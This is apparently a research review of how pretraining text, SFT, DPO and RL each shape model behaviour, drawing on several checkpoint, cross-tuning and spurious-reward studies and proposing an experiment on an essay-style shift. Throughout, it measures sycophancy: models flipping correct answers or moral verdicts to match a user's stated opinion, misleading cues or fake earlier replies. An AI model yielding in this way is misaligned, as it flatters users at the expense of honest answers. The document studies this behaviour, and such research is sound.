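The table shows $I$ for contrary opinions on moral accounts. A sibling is another released model that developers post-trained from the same base.

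| Released model | Base | Own SFT checkpoint | Own DPO checkpoint | Best sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| Tülu 3 70B | −0.01 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

A base model's answers are almost no help in predicting which questions the models trained from it will yield on. For both Think models, SFT established nearly all of this pattern before any preference optimisation. For the Instruct models and Tülu 3 8B, SFT accounts for roughly half of it and DPO for most of the rest. RL after DPO usually changes little, though Olmo 2 32B acquired most of its pattern during RL.

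The effect of DPO here isn't necessarily an effect of human taste, because nobody compared the answers in many of Olmo 3's pairs.

In the peanut account, a contrary opinion raised the flip rate of Hermes 3 from 12% to 94%. Meta's own chat model was built from the same Llama 3.1 8B base, but its rate rose only from 49% to 60%. This is an extreme case, which the researchers picked because the two models differ so much on it.

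A base model might contain the final pattern without showing it in its answers. Huang and Cai tested this by adding the source model's internal activations to the prediction. The base model's activations removed a further 7% of the error for the 7B Olmo 3 models and 17–18% for the 32B models. But activations from other developers' unrelated models also removed up to 3–11%, depending on the target, so part of this gain probably reflects what the accounts are about rather than anything inherited.

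Post-training also had little stable pattern to inherit. During the pretraining of the Olmo, Apertus and SmolLM3 models, even neighbouring checkpoints yielded on largely different questions, with a median $I$ between 0.01 and 0.13. K2-Horizon's pattern was more stable in mid-training, with an $I$ of 0.60 for the 3.7B model, but it still predicted little of the released model's pattern.

### Reinforcement learning straight from the base model

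The Olmo developers also released five models that went from the 7B base straight to RL, without SFT or DPO. For these models, the base model predicts much more. The table gives $I$ for the base model's map, now covering all 13 kinds of pressure. The plain format labels the speakers "User" and "Assistant", and the chat template is the special layout used with deployed chatbots.

| Trained with RL on | Plain format | Chat template |
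|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Code | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| General tasks | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| A mixture | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Instruction following | 0.33 | 0.05 |

In the plain format, the same base predicts only 0.09 of the pattern in Instruct and 0.04 in Think. RL therefore doesn't necessarily rearrange which questions a model yields on, and training on mathematics or code hardly does so. This is roughly what the covariance formula for ideal reward training would predict, because a reward for correct sums has little connection with moral verdicts. Training on instruction following, which is closer to doing what a user wants, changed the pattern most.

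These figures don't show that imitation generally changes a model more than reward does. A model that training had barely altered would also score close to 1, and the RL-only runs may have changed the weights less. The chat-template figures are much lower for three of the five models, so the size of the contrast depends on the prompt. A fairer test would compare SFT and RL runs that had diverged equally from the base model, as measured by KL divergence, for example.

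### Base models that rarely follow a cue

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, reached a different conclusion about base models. They used multiple-choice questions with seven kinds of misleading cue. In one, the user suggests a wrong answer. Others add an irrelevant fact or argument, give worked examples with wrong answers, or insert a fake earlier reply in which the model chose a wrong answer.

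An answer counts as flipped if the model was right without the cue but chose the letter the cue suggested when it was present. In four of five model families, base models flipped 0.2–4% as many answers as their post-trained versions.

Comparing these counts overstates the gap for some models, because the base models had far fewer answers that counted as either flipped or held. The table therefore gives flipped answers as a share of all flipped and held answers, calculated from the published counts.

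| Model | Base: flipped | Base: answers counted | Post-trained: flipped | Post-trained: answers counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3% | 3,173 | 47% | 12,686 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.6% | 3,987 | 32% | 16,458 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.6% | 1,437 | 50% | 11,290 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 7.6% | 3,707 | 65% | 11,046 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54% | 10,248 | 24% | 15,583 |

The gap remains large in four families, but Qwen's base model flips more often than its post-trained version. Gupta and colleagues note that Qwen's developers used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter its pretraining text and to write some of it. That may explain the exception, but their comparison doesn't show whether it does.

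Olmo 2 7B was also tested at the checkpoints between training stages. Among all questions the model had answered correctly without the cue, the flip rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT, the largest change at any stage.

The model's activations also suggest that the shift appears during SFT. For each cue, the researchers averaged the activations when the model flipped and when it held, and subtracted one average from the other. The resulting direction separates flipped from held answers on new datasets, with an average score of 0.755 after SFT and 0.759 in the final model, where 0.5 is chance. The directions after SFT have an average cosine similarity of 0.83 with those in the final model. In this model, then, most of the change came with SFT, which trains by imitation, and DPO and RL added little. However, these results cover only one model lineage, and SFT also taught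 the model to answer multiple-choice questions in the required form.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies measure different things. Gupta and colleagues count only cases where a model abandons a correct answer it reached itself. Huang and Cai assign the model a verdict, often on a debatable moral question, and count any change. It should be easier to get a model to give up a verdict it didn't choose than a fact it knows. Huang and Cai also cite a study of 13 models in which base models rarely gave up their own correct answers under a bare challenge, while post-trained models did.

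Huang and Cai's results on factual claims are closer to those of Gupta and colleagues for one model family. In the plain format, the Llama 3.1 8B base model scores only 0.06 for capitulation on these claims, compared with 0.12 to 0.25 for the three models post-trained from it. Both studies therefore find that this base model capitulates little on facts and that post-training increases capitulation, though the increase is far smaller in Huang and Cai's test. The Olmo 3 7B base model, which Gupta and colleagues didn't test, scores 0.39 on the same claims, so the results also depend on which models are tested.

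Prompt format probably explains part of what remains. Gupta and colleagues gave each base model the same prompts as its post-trained version, prepared with the post-trained model's tokenizer, so the base models probably had to read an unfamiliar chat format. This controls for differences in wording but may leave a base model unable to do the task. Huang and Cai used plain speaker labels and marked the checkpoints that failed a comprehension test.

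Some of the base models may not have been working out their answers. On a set of questions about hindsight, the base versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Olmo each held exactly 81 answers and flipped none. Four models that were working out their answers would be unlikely to match so exactly, but they would match if they all gave the same letter every time. Such a model is right whenever that letter is correct and never follows a cue, so the scoring would record it as perfectly resistant. Gupta and colleagues checked the balance of letters only for the post-trained models. Counting how often each base model chose each letter would settle the question.

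Huang and Cai avoid this problem by testing both orders of the two options and averaging the results. They also cite a study of Olmo 2 7B in which the model started to follow a suggested answer within the first few billion tokens of pretraining. In one of their tests, Gupta and colleagues gave the same model nearly the same cue, and the base model flipped on about 7% of its counted answers. A difference this large within one model more likely comes from the prompt or the scoring than from the training.

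The base models' activations suggest that both training stages contribute to the shift. Gupta and colleagues tested whether they could predict, from a base model's activations, which questions its post-trained version would flip on. Because some questions are harder than others, they subtracted the accuracy of the same prediction without the cue. In the four families other than Qwen, the gain was 0.17 when the user suggested an answer and averaged 0.03 for the other cues. The effect of a user's stated opinion, the cue that Huang and Cai rely on most, is therefore the easiest to detect in a base model's activations, even when the model's answers seem unaffected.

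The evidence indicates that many base models already tend to follow an opinion stated by the user, but not that they already tend to follow misleading examples or fake earlier replies. Post-training may well create the susceptibility to those. Giving the base models in both studies the same questions, in both prompt formats, would show how much the results really disagree.

### Loss of variety

A change in the average output and a loss of variety can arise at different training stages. One way to measure variety is the branching factor, roughly the number of next tokens a model is effectively choosing between. A model that chooses evenly among four tokens has a branching factor of 4. If it gives one of them a 97% probability and the others 1% each, the branching factor is about 1.2.

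In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Yang (2026) compared the branching factor of base and post-trained models and found that post-training sharply concentrates probability near the start of an answer. But the branching factor also falls as an answer gets longer, even in base models. To separate the two effects, Yang replaced the text a model had written so far with random tokens. Both before and after post-training, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued from its own words. Part of the narrowing therefore comes from the model following its own earlier text, so comparisons between checkpoints have to use the same position in the answer.

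For Olmo 2, Yang's comparison uses the DPO checkpoint as the post-trained model. The ratio between the two branching factors therefore combines the effects of SFT and DPO, and we can't tell from it how much each contributed. In Olmo 3, entropy fell between the SFT and DPO checkpoints, which shows that narrowing continued during preference optimisation.

SFT alone can also produce narrow outputs. On a set of exam questions, versions of Llama that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 had a lower branching factor than ordinary post-trained models at every matched length. Some of this narrowness may come from DeepSeek-R1's own RL, through the answers they imitated. Step-by-step reasoning may also be more predictable than a direct answer, whoever writes it.

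### The order of the stages

Released checkpoints follow the developer's chosen order of training stages, so they can't show what would have happened if RL had come before DPO. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the order in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, using survey questions on which two groups of Americans give different majority answers. One comparison was between Democrats and Republicans, and others divided people by education or religion.

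They made 11 training corpora in which the first group's answers made up from 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10%. They then trained three base models in five ways: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then RL, and SFT then both in either order. Every stage before the last used a balanced corpus, so any imbalance came from the last stage. For RL, they used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several sampled answers to the same prompt.

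The agreement score is the number of answers that match the first group's majority, divided by the number that match either group's. If 70% of the training examples come from the first group, a model that reproduces the corpus should score 0.7. On questions that the training covered, all five routes, including SFT alone, pushed the score further from 0.5 than the corpus was.

This counts against the simple version of the mixture account, in which imitation reproduces the proportions of the corpus and only reward exaggerates them. Always choosing the most probable answer could turn a 70% tendency into 100%, but Liu and colleagues found the same pattern using the full probabilities. In practice, fine-tuning can therefore amplify a majority by itself. The amplification nearly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. On questions outside the training data, the models still moved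 towards the majority, but less.

SFT alone and the two routes ending in DPO amplified the imbalance more than the two ending in GRPO. Amplification was weakest when SFT was followed by DPO and then GRPO, but strong when the order of DPO and GRPO was reversed. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes the model so confident that all its sampled answers agree, which leaves GRPO with no differences in reward to learn from. For example, if a model picks one option 99% of the time, eight samples will all agree for about 92% of prompts, compared with fewer than 2% if it picks that option 60% of the time.

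The change between two neighbouring checkpoints therefore depends on more than the method used between them. In many of the lineages that Huang and Cai followed, GRPO made little difference after DPO, perhaps partly because DPO had left little for it to change.

A later stage may also fail to remove what an earlier one taught. Liu and colleagues used SFT to give Llama 3.1 8B different political preferences, then trained it further. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced corpus removed any of these preferences. DPO on a balanced corpus left them almost unchanged, and removing a strong preference required a corpus in which a clear majority of answers opposed it. In some training sequences that included GRPO, no mixture of answers restored balance. In these cases, the final preference can come almost entirely from the first round of SFT, even though the last stage used a preference method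 or a reward.

Models with similar final preferences can differ in how easily their answers change. Liu and colleagues used several interventions to try to change the answers of models that favoured Republican positions. Under one, called Override, two-stage models that had been neutral after their first stage changed 10% of their answers, compared with 2% for those that had favoured Republicans from the start.

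### A Chinese turn of phrase

Readers of English often treat "it's not X, it's Y" as a sign of chatbot writing. Chinese has a close equivalent, *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"). *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) traced this pattern from commercial models back to reward models and training stages.

GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, GLM and Qwen models gave 5,285 answers to 1,061 Chinese prompts. The models used the construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as often per Chinese character as a collection of human writing did. The human texts answered different prompts, so some of the gap may come from differences in subject matter. The search also counted more forms of the construction in the human texts, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

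The construction is useful when someone might believe X. In a sample of 307 uses by the models, 52.8% were correct but unnecessary, either because nothing in the context had suggested X or because the answer had already ruled it out. The share was 33.3% among human uses, but the sample included only 33 of them. A language model assigned the labels, and the researchers then audited them.

To test whether rewards favour the "not X, but Y" construction, Peng and colleagues reversed it to "Y, not X" and scored both versions with five public reward models. For unnecessary uses, three of the five scored the original order higher in 68–77% of untied comparisons. This pattern persisted when the two versions had equal quality scores. A fourth model favoured the original order only weakly, and the fifth favoured the reversed order. Because both versions reject X, the test doesn't show whether reward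 models give an answer a higher score for rejecting X at all.

Two language models judged the original against a version that stated only Y. When nothing in the context had suggested X, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the original an average score of 0.63, where 0.5 is a tie, and GPT-6.1-sol gave it 0.52. Neither judge favoured the construction more strongly when the context made it necessary, so training a model on such a judge's scores would encourage necessary and unnecessary uses alike.

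In open models, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference optimisation both tended to make the construction more frequent. Imitating examples and learning from comparisons can therefore shift a habit in the same direction.

It is less certain that the same stages explain the habit in commercial models. Peng and colleagues measured the construction's frequency in the open checkpoints per character, including punctuation and spaces, but compared the commercial models with people per Chinese character. The same text scores lower on the first measure, so the two figures can't be compared directly. If the finished open models use the construction about as often as people do, their checkpoints can't show where the commercial excess came from, even if every stage raises the frequency a little.

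The same limit applies to the other studies of training stages, since they depend on models whose developers publish checkpoints. Tülu 3, Hermes 3 and Meta's chat models share a base, yet the questions one of them yields on are a poor guide to those the others yield on. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic start from different base models and don't publish their post-training data or rewards, so an open recipe is probably an even weaker guide to their models. It can show that SFT can produce a given shift, but only measurements on a company's own checkpoints could show that SFT produced the shift in the students' essays.

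## Experiments that separate the training text from the reward

Comparing a model's checkpoints from before and after reward training shows what the reward did to that model, but not what the same reward would have done to a model trained on different text. Separating the effects of the text and the reward requires training those other models too.

### The two-by-two design

Suppose researchers choose two corpora, A and B, and two rewards, 0 and 1, and train a model on each of the four combinations. They keep everything else the same, including the architecture, the amount of training, the prompts and the sampling settings. Let $m_{A0}$ be the average embedding of the outputs of the model with corpus A and reward 0, and likewise for the other three. The text effect, the reward effect and the interaction are then

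$$T = m_{B0} - m_{A0}, \qquad R = m_{A1} - m_{A0},$$

$$I = m_{B1} - m_{B0} - m_{A1} + m_{A0}.$$

All three are displacement vectors, and they add up to the whole shift from the first model to the last:

$$m_{B1} - m_{A0} = T + R + I.$$

The interaction is the part that appears only when corpus B and reward 1 are used together. In this invented example, the first coordinate measures formality and the second measures how balanced the conclusion is.

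| | Reward 0 | Reward 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus A | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Corpus B | (2, 0) | (6, 4) |

Here the text effect $T$ is (2, 0), the reward effect $R$ is (1, 1) and the interaction $I$ is (3, 3), which sum to a total shift of (6, 4). Along the direction of that total shift, the text effect accounts for 23% of the movement, the reward effect for 19% and the interaction for 58%.

Suppose a developer has the model at (6, 4) and wants to undo its shift. Going back to reward 0 would undo 77% of it. Keeping reward 1 but going back to corpus A would undo 81%. These figures add up to 158% because each includes the interaction. The developer could split the interaction equally, which gives the text 52% and the reward 48%, but the data don't support an equal split over any other.

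Comparing checkpoints covers only one row of the table. For corpus B, it would show that the model moves by (4, 4) during reward training, four times as far as the same reward moves the model trained on corpus A.

Models in the reward 0 condition could skip reward training, but then the models would also differ in how long they trained. A better control is to train them with a reward unrelated to their answers, such as a coin toss.

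Two runs of the same recipe never give quite the same model, so researchers need several runs per combination. Noise also makes the interaction look longer than it is. Suppose chance changes each of an embedding's 384 coordinates by about 0.005 from run to run. With one run per combination, a true interaction of zero would have a measured length of about 0.2, nearly as long as some of the shifts in the essay-revision study. Measuring the interaction along a direction chosen beforehand avoids this overestimate.

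### Swapping instruction data between two models

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) investigated where language models' cognitive biases come from. Using a method they call cross-tuning, they separately fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 (conversations with an assistant) and Flan (over 1,000 language tasks). They repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds.

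The researchers tested 32 biases by comparing pairs of prompts. To test for anchoring, they asked the model in one prompt how much to allocate to some purpose, and in the other they first asked whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the average answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Each model's 32 scores form a vector, so they could measure the distance between any two models.

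| Models grouped by | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Chance | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Models built from the same pretrained model were about 11% closer to one another than to the rest, compared with 4% for models that shared instruction data and 1% for random groups. The pretrained model therefore mattered more than the instruction data, but neither explained most of the variation. Grouping by pretrained model scored only 0.10 on a standard measure of how well groups separate, which runs from −1 to 1.

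On one measure of belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable), fine-tuning brought out the bias, but the pretrained model largely determined its direction. Both pretrained models scored close to zero. In their original fine-tuned versions, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. After the swap, most models built from OLMo still had negative scores, and most of those built from T5 still had positive ones. From a comparison of checkpoints alone, one would attribute the whole change to fine-tuning.

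OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and pretraining text, so the experiment can't show that text alone caused the difference. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, two models more alike in size and design, that other developers had fine-tuned. Their own runs used LoRA and only 350,000 examples per set, and heavier fine-tuning might have overridden more of what the models learned in pretraining. Heavier fine-tuning could also explain why Huang and Cai found so little resemblance between models that developers had post-trained from the same base, though they measured something different.

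The main limitation is that no model in the main experiment was trained with a reward. The experiment compared the effects of text learned early and text learned late. Its result is evidence that early text can outweigh late text, but it doesn't show whether training text outweighs reward.

### Rewarding models pretrained on known mixtures

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, studied how the training text changes the effect of a reward. They pretrained models with 150 million or 1 billion parameters from scratch on text mixtures they had chosen, then trained them with RL on school mathematics problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earned 0, whatever the format.

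Most mixtures contained general mathematical text plus some combination of three sets of worked problems. The solutions in TinyGSM are code written by GPT-3.5, those in OpenMathInstruct1 are code written by Mixtral, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are ordinary language written by Llama 3.1 405B. Each set has a recognisable format, so the researchers could tell which set a model was imitating in each answer.

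When the researchers trained a 150-million-parameter model on all three, its answers were initially a mixture of the formats. Within one pass through the RL problems, nearly all its answers were in TinyGSM's format. Accuracy rose most during the same period. In every mixture they tested, one format became dominant during RL and the others declined, although the dominant format wasn't always the same.

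Two of their runs nearly form a two-by-two experiment. Both used TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 as training data, with four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 in one run and eight in the other. The table gives the share of answers in OpenMathInstruct1's format.

| Copies in pretraining | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62% | Few |
| 8 | Similar | Nearly all |

The extra copies made little difference to the format before RL, but they determined which format dominated after it. If we round the last column to 0% and 100%, the text effect is about zero and the interaction is about 100 percentage points. A researcher who compared only the two pretrained models would have concluded that the extra copies hardly affected the format.

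In most of Zhao and colleagues' runs, the most accurate format won, but neither accuracy nor frequency always predicted the winner. With four copies, OpenMathInstruct1's format lost even though it was more than twice as common as TinyGSM's at the start. With eight copies, TinyGSM's format lost despite being more accurate at the start, and the finished model solved fewer problems than the one trained with four copies. Zhao and colleagues regard the eight-copy result as a failure of RL.

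Ideal reward training can't raise a format above its share of the correct answers, so it wouldn't produce such a complete takeover. Suppose that on every problem, 30% of the four-copy model's answers in TinyGSM's format had been correct, and 15% of those in the other format. TinyGSM's format started at 28% of answers, so every 100 answers would have included 8.4 correct ones in that format and 9.3 in the other. TinyGSM's format would then have made up 47% of the correct answers.

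It may be easier for training to change the format a small model starts in than to teach it which particular answers are right. If so, the effective reward for a format is its accuracy, and strong training should put nearly all the probability on the most accurate format. This would explain most of the runs, but not the one with eight copies.

Model size also changed the outcome. The 1-billion-parameter model, trained on the same three sets, moved towards ordinary language, even though that was its least common format before RL and the TinyGSM format was more accurate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more capacity to solve problems in ordinary language.

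The shift also depended on how the model was trained. When the penalty for moving away from the starting model was ten times larger, some answers stayed in ordinary language, and accuracy was about the same. The researchers also ran a version that used the reward only to select training text. They sampled 64 answers to each problem, kept the correct ones, removed duplicates and fine-tuned the original model on those that remained. This produced only a mild shift towards one format. They think the shift was mild because each round started again from the original model.

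These results are the clearest evidence that training text and reward can interact strongly, but they cover only the format of mathematical solutions in small models. They show how the text changes a reward's effect. Because all the runs used the same kind of reward, they don't show how a different kind would change the results.

These experiments also make it less likely that the essay shift arose because RL simply amplified whichever style dominated each company's training text. If it did, and small changes in the mixture or in model size can determine which style dominates, then OpenAI, Google and Anthropic should often have ended up with different styles. A shared direction is easier to explain if their corpora or their rewards all strongly favour the same style.

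### Rewards that carry no information

Researchers can also run RL with a random reward, such as a coin toss. This reward doesn't correlate with any feature of the text, so a consistent shift would have to come from the training algorithm acting on the model's existing tendencies.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rewards. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

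| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers at random produced nearly three quarters of the gain that correct rewards produced. But random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo 2 models, and sometimes made them worse.

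Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions before RL, although it had no way to run the code. It solved 61% of the problems when it used code and 28% when it didn't. Training with random rewards eventually raised the use of code to 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this increase would have added about 10 points, roughly half the gain.

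Shao and colleagues also changed Qwen's use of Python directly. Making Qwen begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points, but the same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 21.6 points. When they rewarded boxed answers only if the response contained no Python, the reward no longer improved Qwen's accuracy.

With most of the rewards, the model's use of code rose and stayed high. With correct rewards, it rose at first, then fell as the model got better at reasoning in ordinary language. So rewards with little in common can shift a model's style in the same direction early in training, and the content of the reward may matter more later.

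#### Why a random reward has any effect

GRPO, the RL method in these experiments, reinforces the answers that beat their group's average, so the effects of random rewards should cancel out.

But GRPO also limits, or clips, each update. Once a token's probability has risen by a set proportion, say 20%, the algorithm stops raising it. A token at 80% can therefore gain up to 16 percentage points in one update, while a token at 1% can gain only 0.2. Shao and colleagues argue that this favours whatever the model already tends to write. When they switched clipping off, their main runs no longer showed a steady increase in code. Further runs without clipping varied so much that some improved by chance. The first version of their paper left the exact mechanism open, but in a 2026 revision they name clipping as the explanation.

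Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, where they derive a limit on the clipping bias and conclude that it is too small to teach the model anything useful. In their analysis, clipping instead lowers entropy, which doesn't by itself improve accuracy. They attribute the gains to the model's strength, because a model that is usually right produces few wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. They also report gains in Llama and QwQ models.

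Clipping may not explain the gains in accuracy, but its effect on entropy is another way RL can make a model's outputs less varied, even if no rater prefers familiar text.

#### Whether the gains were memorised answers

Another possible explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8%. Neither model did so for any problem from a newer benchmark.

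Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on arithmetic problems that a program had just generated. Correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model's ability. They conclude that spurious rewards help Qwen retrieve answers it has memorised. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes the same explanation and looks for the mechanism inside the model.

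Wu and colleagues also found that some of the apparent gain came from the prompt. Qwen's base model did much worse on MATH-500 when they used the official chat template. RL may partly have taught the model to handle the template, bringing its performance back to what it had been without one. A study of style could make the same mistake by crediting a reward with a shift that the base model would have shown under a different prompt.

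Contamination can't be the whole explanation if random rewards also help on new problems. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, report such gains on synthetic problems. They compared two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. They trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each set of answers.

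| Who wrote the stored answers | Average gain, end of pretraining | Average gain, start of mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint from the end of pretraining | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Checkpoint from the start of mid-training | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set. The answers and rewards were identical, so the difference must come from the models themselves, which differed mainly in their mid-training text. Chen and colleagues' account therefore cannot be a complete explanation, because the random reward reinforced the same number of wrong answers in both checkpoints.

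Mao and colleagues emphasise the best runs, one of which went from 13.5% to 80%. The averages are better evidence, because picking the best of 16 runs by their test scores uses the correct answers, which the random reward was meant to exclude. Large gains in a few runs also don't show a consistent shift.

They found that the results depended on the prompt in a similar way. When they replaced the problems with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%.

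*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, describes the question as open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. None of them measured prose style. But they do show that a change during RL doesn't prove that the reward favoured it, and that testing this requires a random-reward control.

### What each possible cause predicts

The table compares four possible causes of a shift. "Human text" means people's writing in the corpus differs on average from the drafts, and "chatbot text" means the model imitates earlier models. "Reward preference" means the reward gives higher scores to outputs that are further in the direction of the shift. "RL itself" means reward training strengthens the model's existing habits, regardless of what is rewarded. Each column covers the case where that cause acts alone.

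| Observation | Human text | Chatbot text | Reward preference | RL itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's displacement | Full shift | Full shift if the text came before post-training | None | Small, in the final direction |
| Larger β | No change | No change | Shift grows, then levels off | Shift grows |
| SFT only, on human answers | Full shift | Small or none | None | Small |
| SFT only, on chatbot answers | Shift may change | Full shift | None | Small |
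| Random reward | No change | No change | None | Shift appears |
| Reversed reward | No change | No change | Shift reverses | Shift remains |
| Corpus without chatbot text | No change | Shift disappears | Little change | Depends on the new model's habits |
| Reward model built on another base | No change | No change | Changes only if the preference was inherited | No change |

No single row distinguishes all four causes. If the base model already shows the full shift, it could have learned it from text written by people or by chatbots. Removing the chatbot text from the training data would separate these two causes. If the shift grows with β, it could come from what the reward scores highly or from RL itself, and reversing the reward would show which.

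Rewarding wrong answers does not always reverse what the reward favours. Shao and colleagues rewarded wrong answers that the model often gave, and they suggest that the reasoning behind many of these answers was largely sound. Researchers would have to change the sign of the whole reward score to reverse a preference for style.

When several causes act together, reversing the reward can still measure the effect of one of them. Suppose a model gives formal answers 60% of the time before RL, 80% after RL with a reward for formality, and 36% after RL with the reversed reward. Half the difference between the last two figures, 22 points, is the effect of the reward's preference. Their average is 58%, close to the starting point, so RL had little effect beyond that preference. If the reversed reward had left the model at 70%, the average would be 75%. RL would then have added about 15 points regardless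 of the reward's preference, and the preference would account for only 5.

If training the reward model from a different base model on the same comparisons changes the shift, part of the "reward preference" did not come from the raters.

### An experiment on the essay shift

A two-by-two experiment could test which causes are able to produce the common direction of the commercial models' revisions.

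The first factor is the text that the models imitate. One version of this text would be entirely human-written, with web text from before 2022, human answers in mid-training, and drafts revised by human editors for SFT. The other version would have the same number of tokens but replace some of the human writing at each stage with chatbot text. About 24% of its web pages would be AI-written or AI-edited, as in a 2026 crawl, and a chatbot would revise the same drafts for SFT.

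The second factor is the reward. Researchers would train one reward model on at least 100,000 human comparisons of revised texts and use it for every language model. Half the language models would train on its real scores. For the other half, the researchers would shuffle the scores among the answers to each prompt, which keeps the spread of the scores but removes their link to human preferences.

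Models of about 7 billion parameters would probably be large enough to revise an essay. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 GPU hours for each of their models, so three pretraining runs for each of the two versions of the text would take roughly 120,000 GPU hours. Each of the six models would then go through reward training twice, once with each kind of score.

All the models would revise the 86 student essays, which the researchers would have to keep out of the training text. They would also revise drafts on ten or more other topics, so that the result doesn't depend on the essays' topic, self-driving cars. Several human editors would each revise the complete set under the same instructions, as a baseline. Researchers would sample several revisions of each draft at temperature 1, with top-p switched off.

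The main measure needs a direction chosen in advance. Researchers could average the commercial models' displacements on half the essays, after scaling each company's average to length 1, and call the result $u$, itself scaled to length 1. On the other half, the score for a group of revisions is

$$S = 100 \times \frac{\bar\delta \cdot u}{\bar\delta_{\text{commercial}} \cdot u},$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the group's mean displacement. A score of 100 means that the model moves the essays as far along this direction as the commercial models do. The agreement score $R$ would show whether the displacements are consistent, and a second embedding program, together with counts of pronouns and adjectives, would show whether the result depends on the choice of embedding.

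The table shows invented results that would support each answer, assuming that the human editors score about 10.

| Answer | Human text, shuffled reward | Chatbot text, shuffled reward | Human text, real reward | Chatbot text, real reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Chatbot text | 10 | 80 | 10 | 80 |
| Reward | 10 | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| Chatbot text and reward, adding up | 10 | 45 | 45 | 80 |
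| Chatbot text and reward, interacting | 10 | 20 | 20 | 80 |

In the last row, the interaction is $80 - 20 - 20 + 10 = 50$. If complete training runs with the same recipe differed by about 10 points, three runs per combination would give the interaction a standard error of about 12. An interaction of 50 would then be clear, but one of 15 could easily be due to chance.

RL itself could also produce the first row's high scores in all four columns. Measuring each model just before reward training would show whether it does. If the score is already near 80, the human text and the SFT examples are enough to cause the shift. If it is near 10 and rises even with shuffled scores, RL itself causes the shift.

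If chatbot text turns out to matter, cross-tuning could show whether its effect comes from the web pages used in pretraining or from the SFT data. Researchers would use the chatbot's SFT revisions to fine-tune the model pretrained on human text, and the human editors' revisions to fine-tune the other model. If the score depends mainly on which revisions a model was tuned on, the web pages matter little. If the real reward matters, researchers could repeat the RL with the scores reversed, and again with a reward model built on a different base. The reversed runs would need a small β, since strong training against a reward for good writing could produce unreadable text.

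All four scores might also stay near 10, which would point to something the experiment left out, such as the companies' system prompts, a different kind of reward or the much larger size of commercial models. Zhao and colleagues found that model size alone can change which format RL favours, so a clear result at 7 billion parameters would still need repeating at another size.

A cheaper version would skip the pretraining and start from one existing base model trained only on text from before 2022. Researchers could then vary the SFT revisions (human or chatbot) and the reward (real or shuffled). This could separate the effect of imitating chatbot answers from the effect of optimising a reward, but it couldn't measure the effect of chatbot text on the web. It would take a small fraction of the computation, and most of the money would go to people who revise and compare essays.
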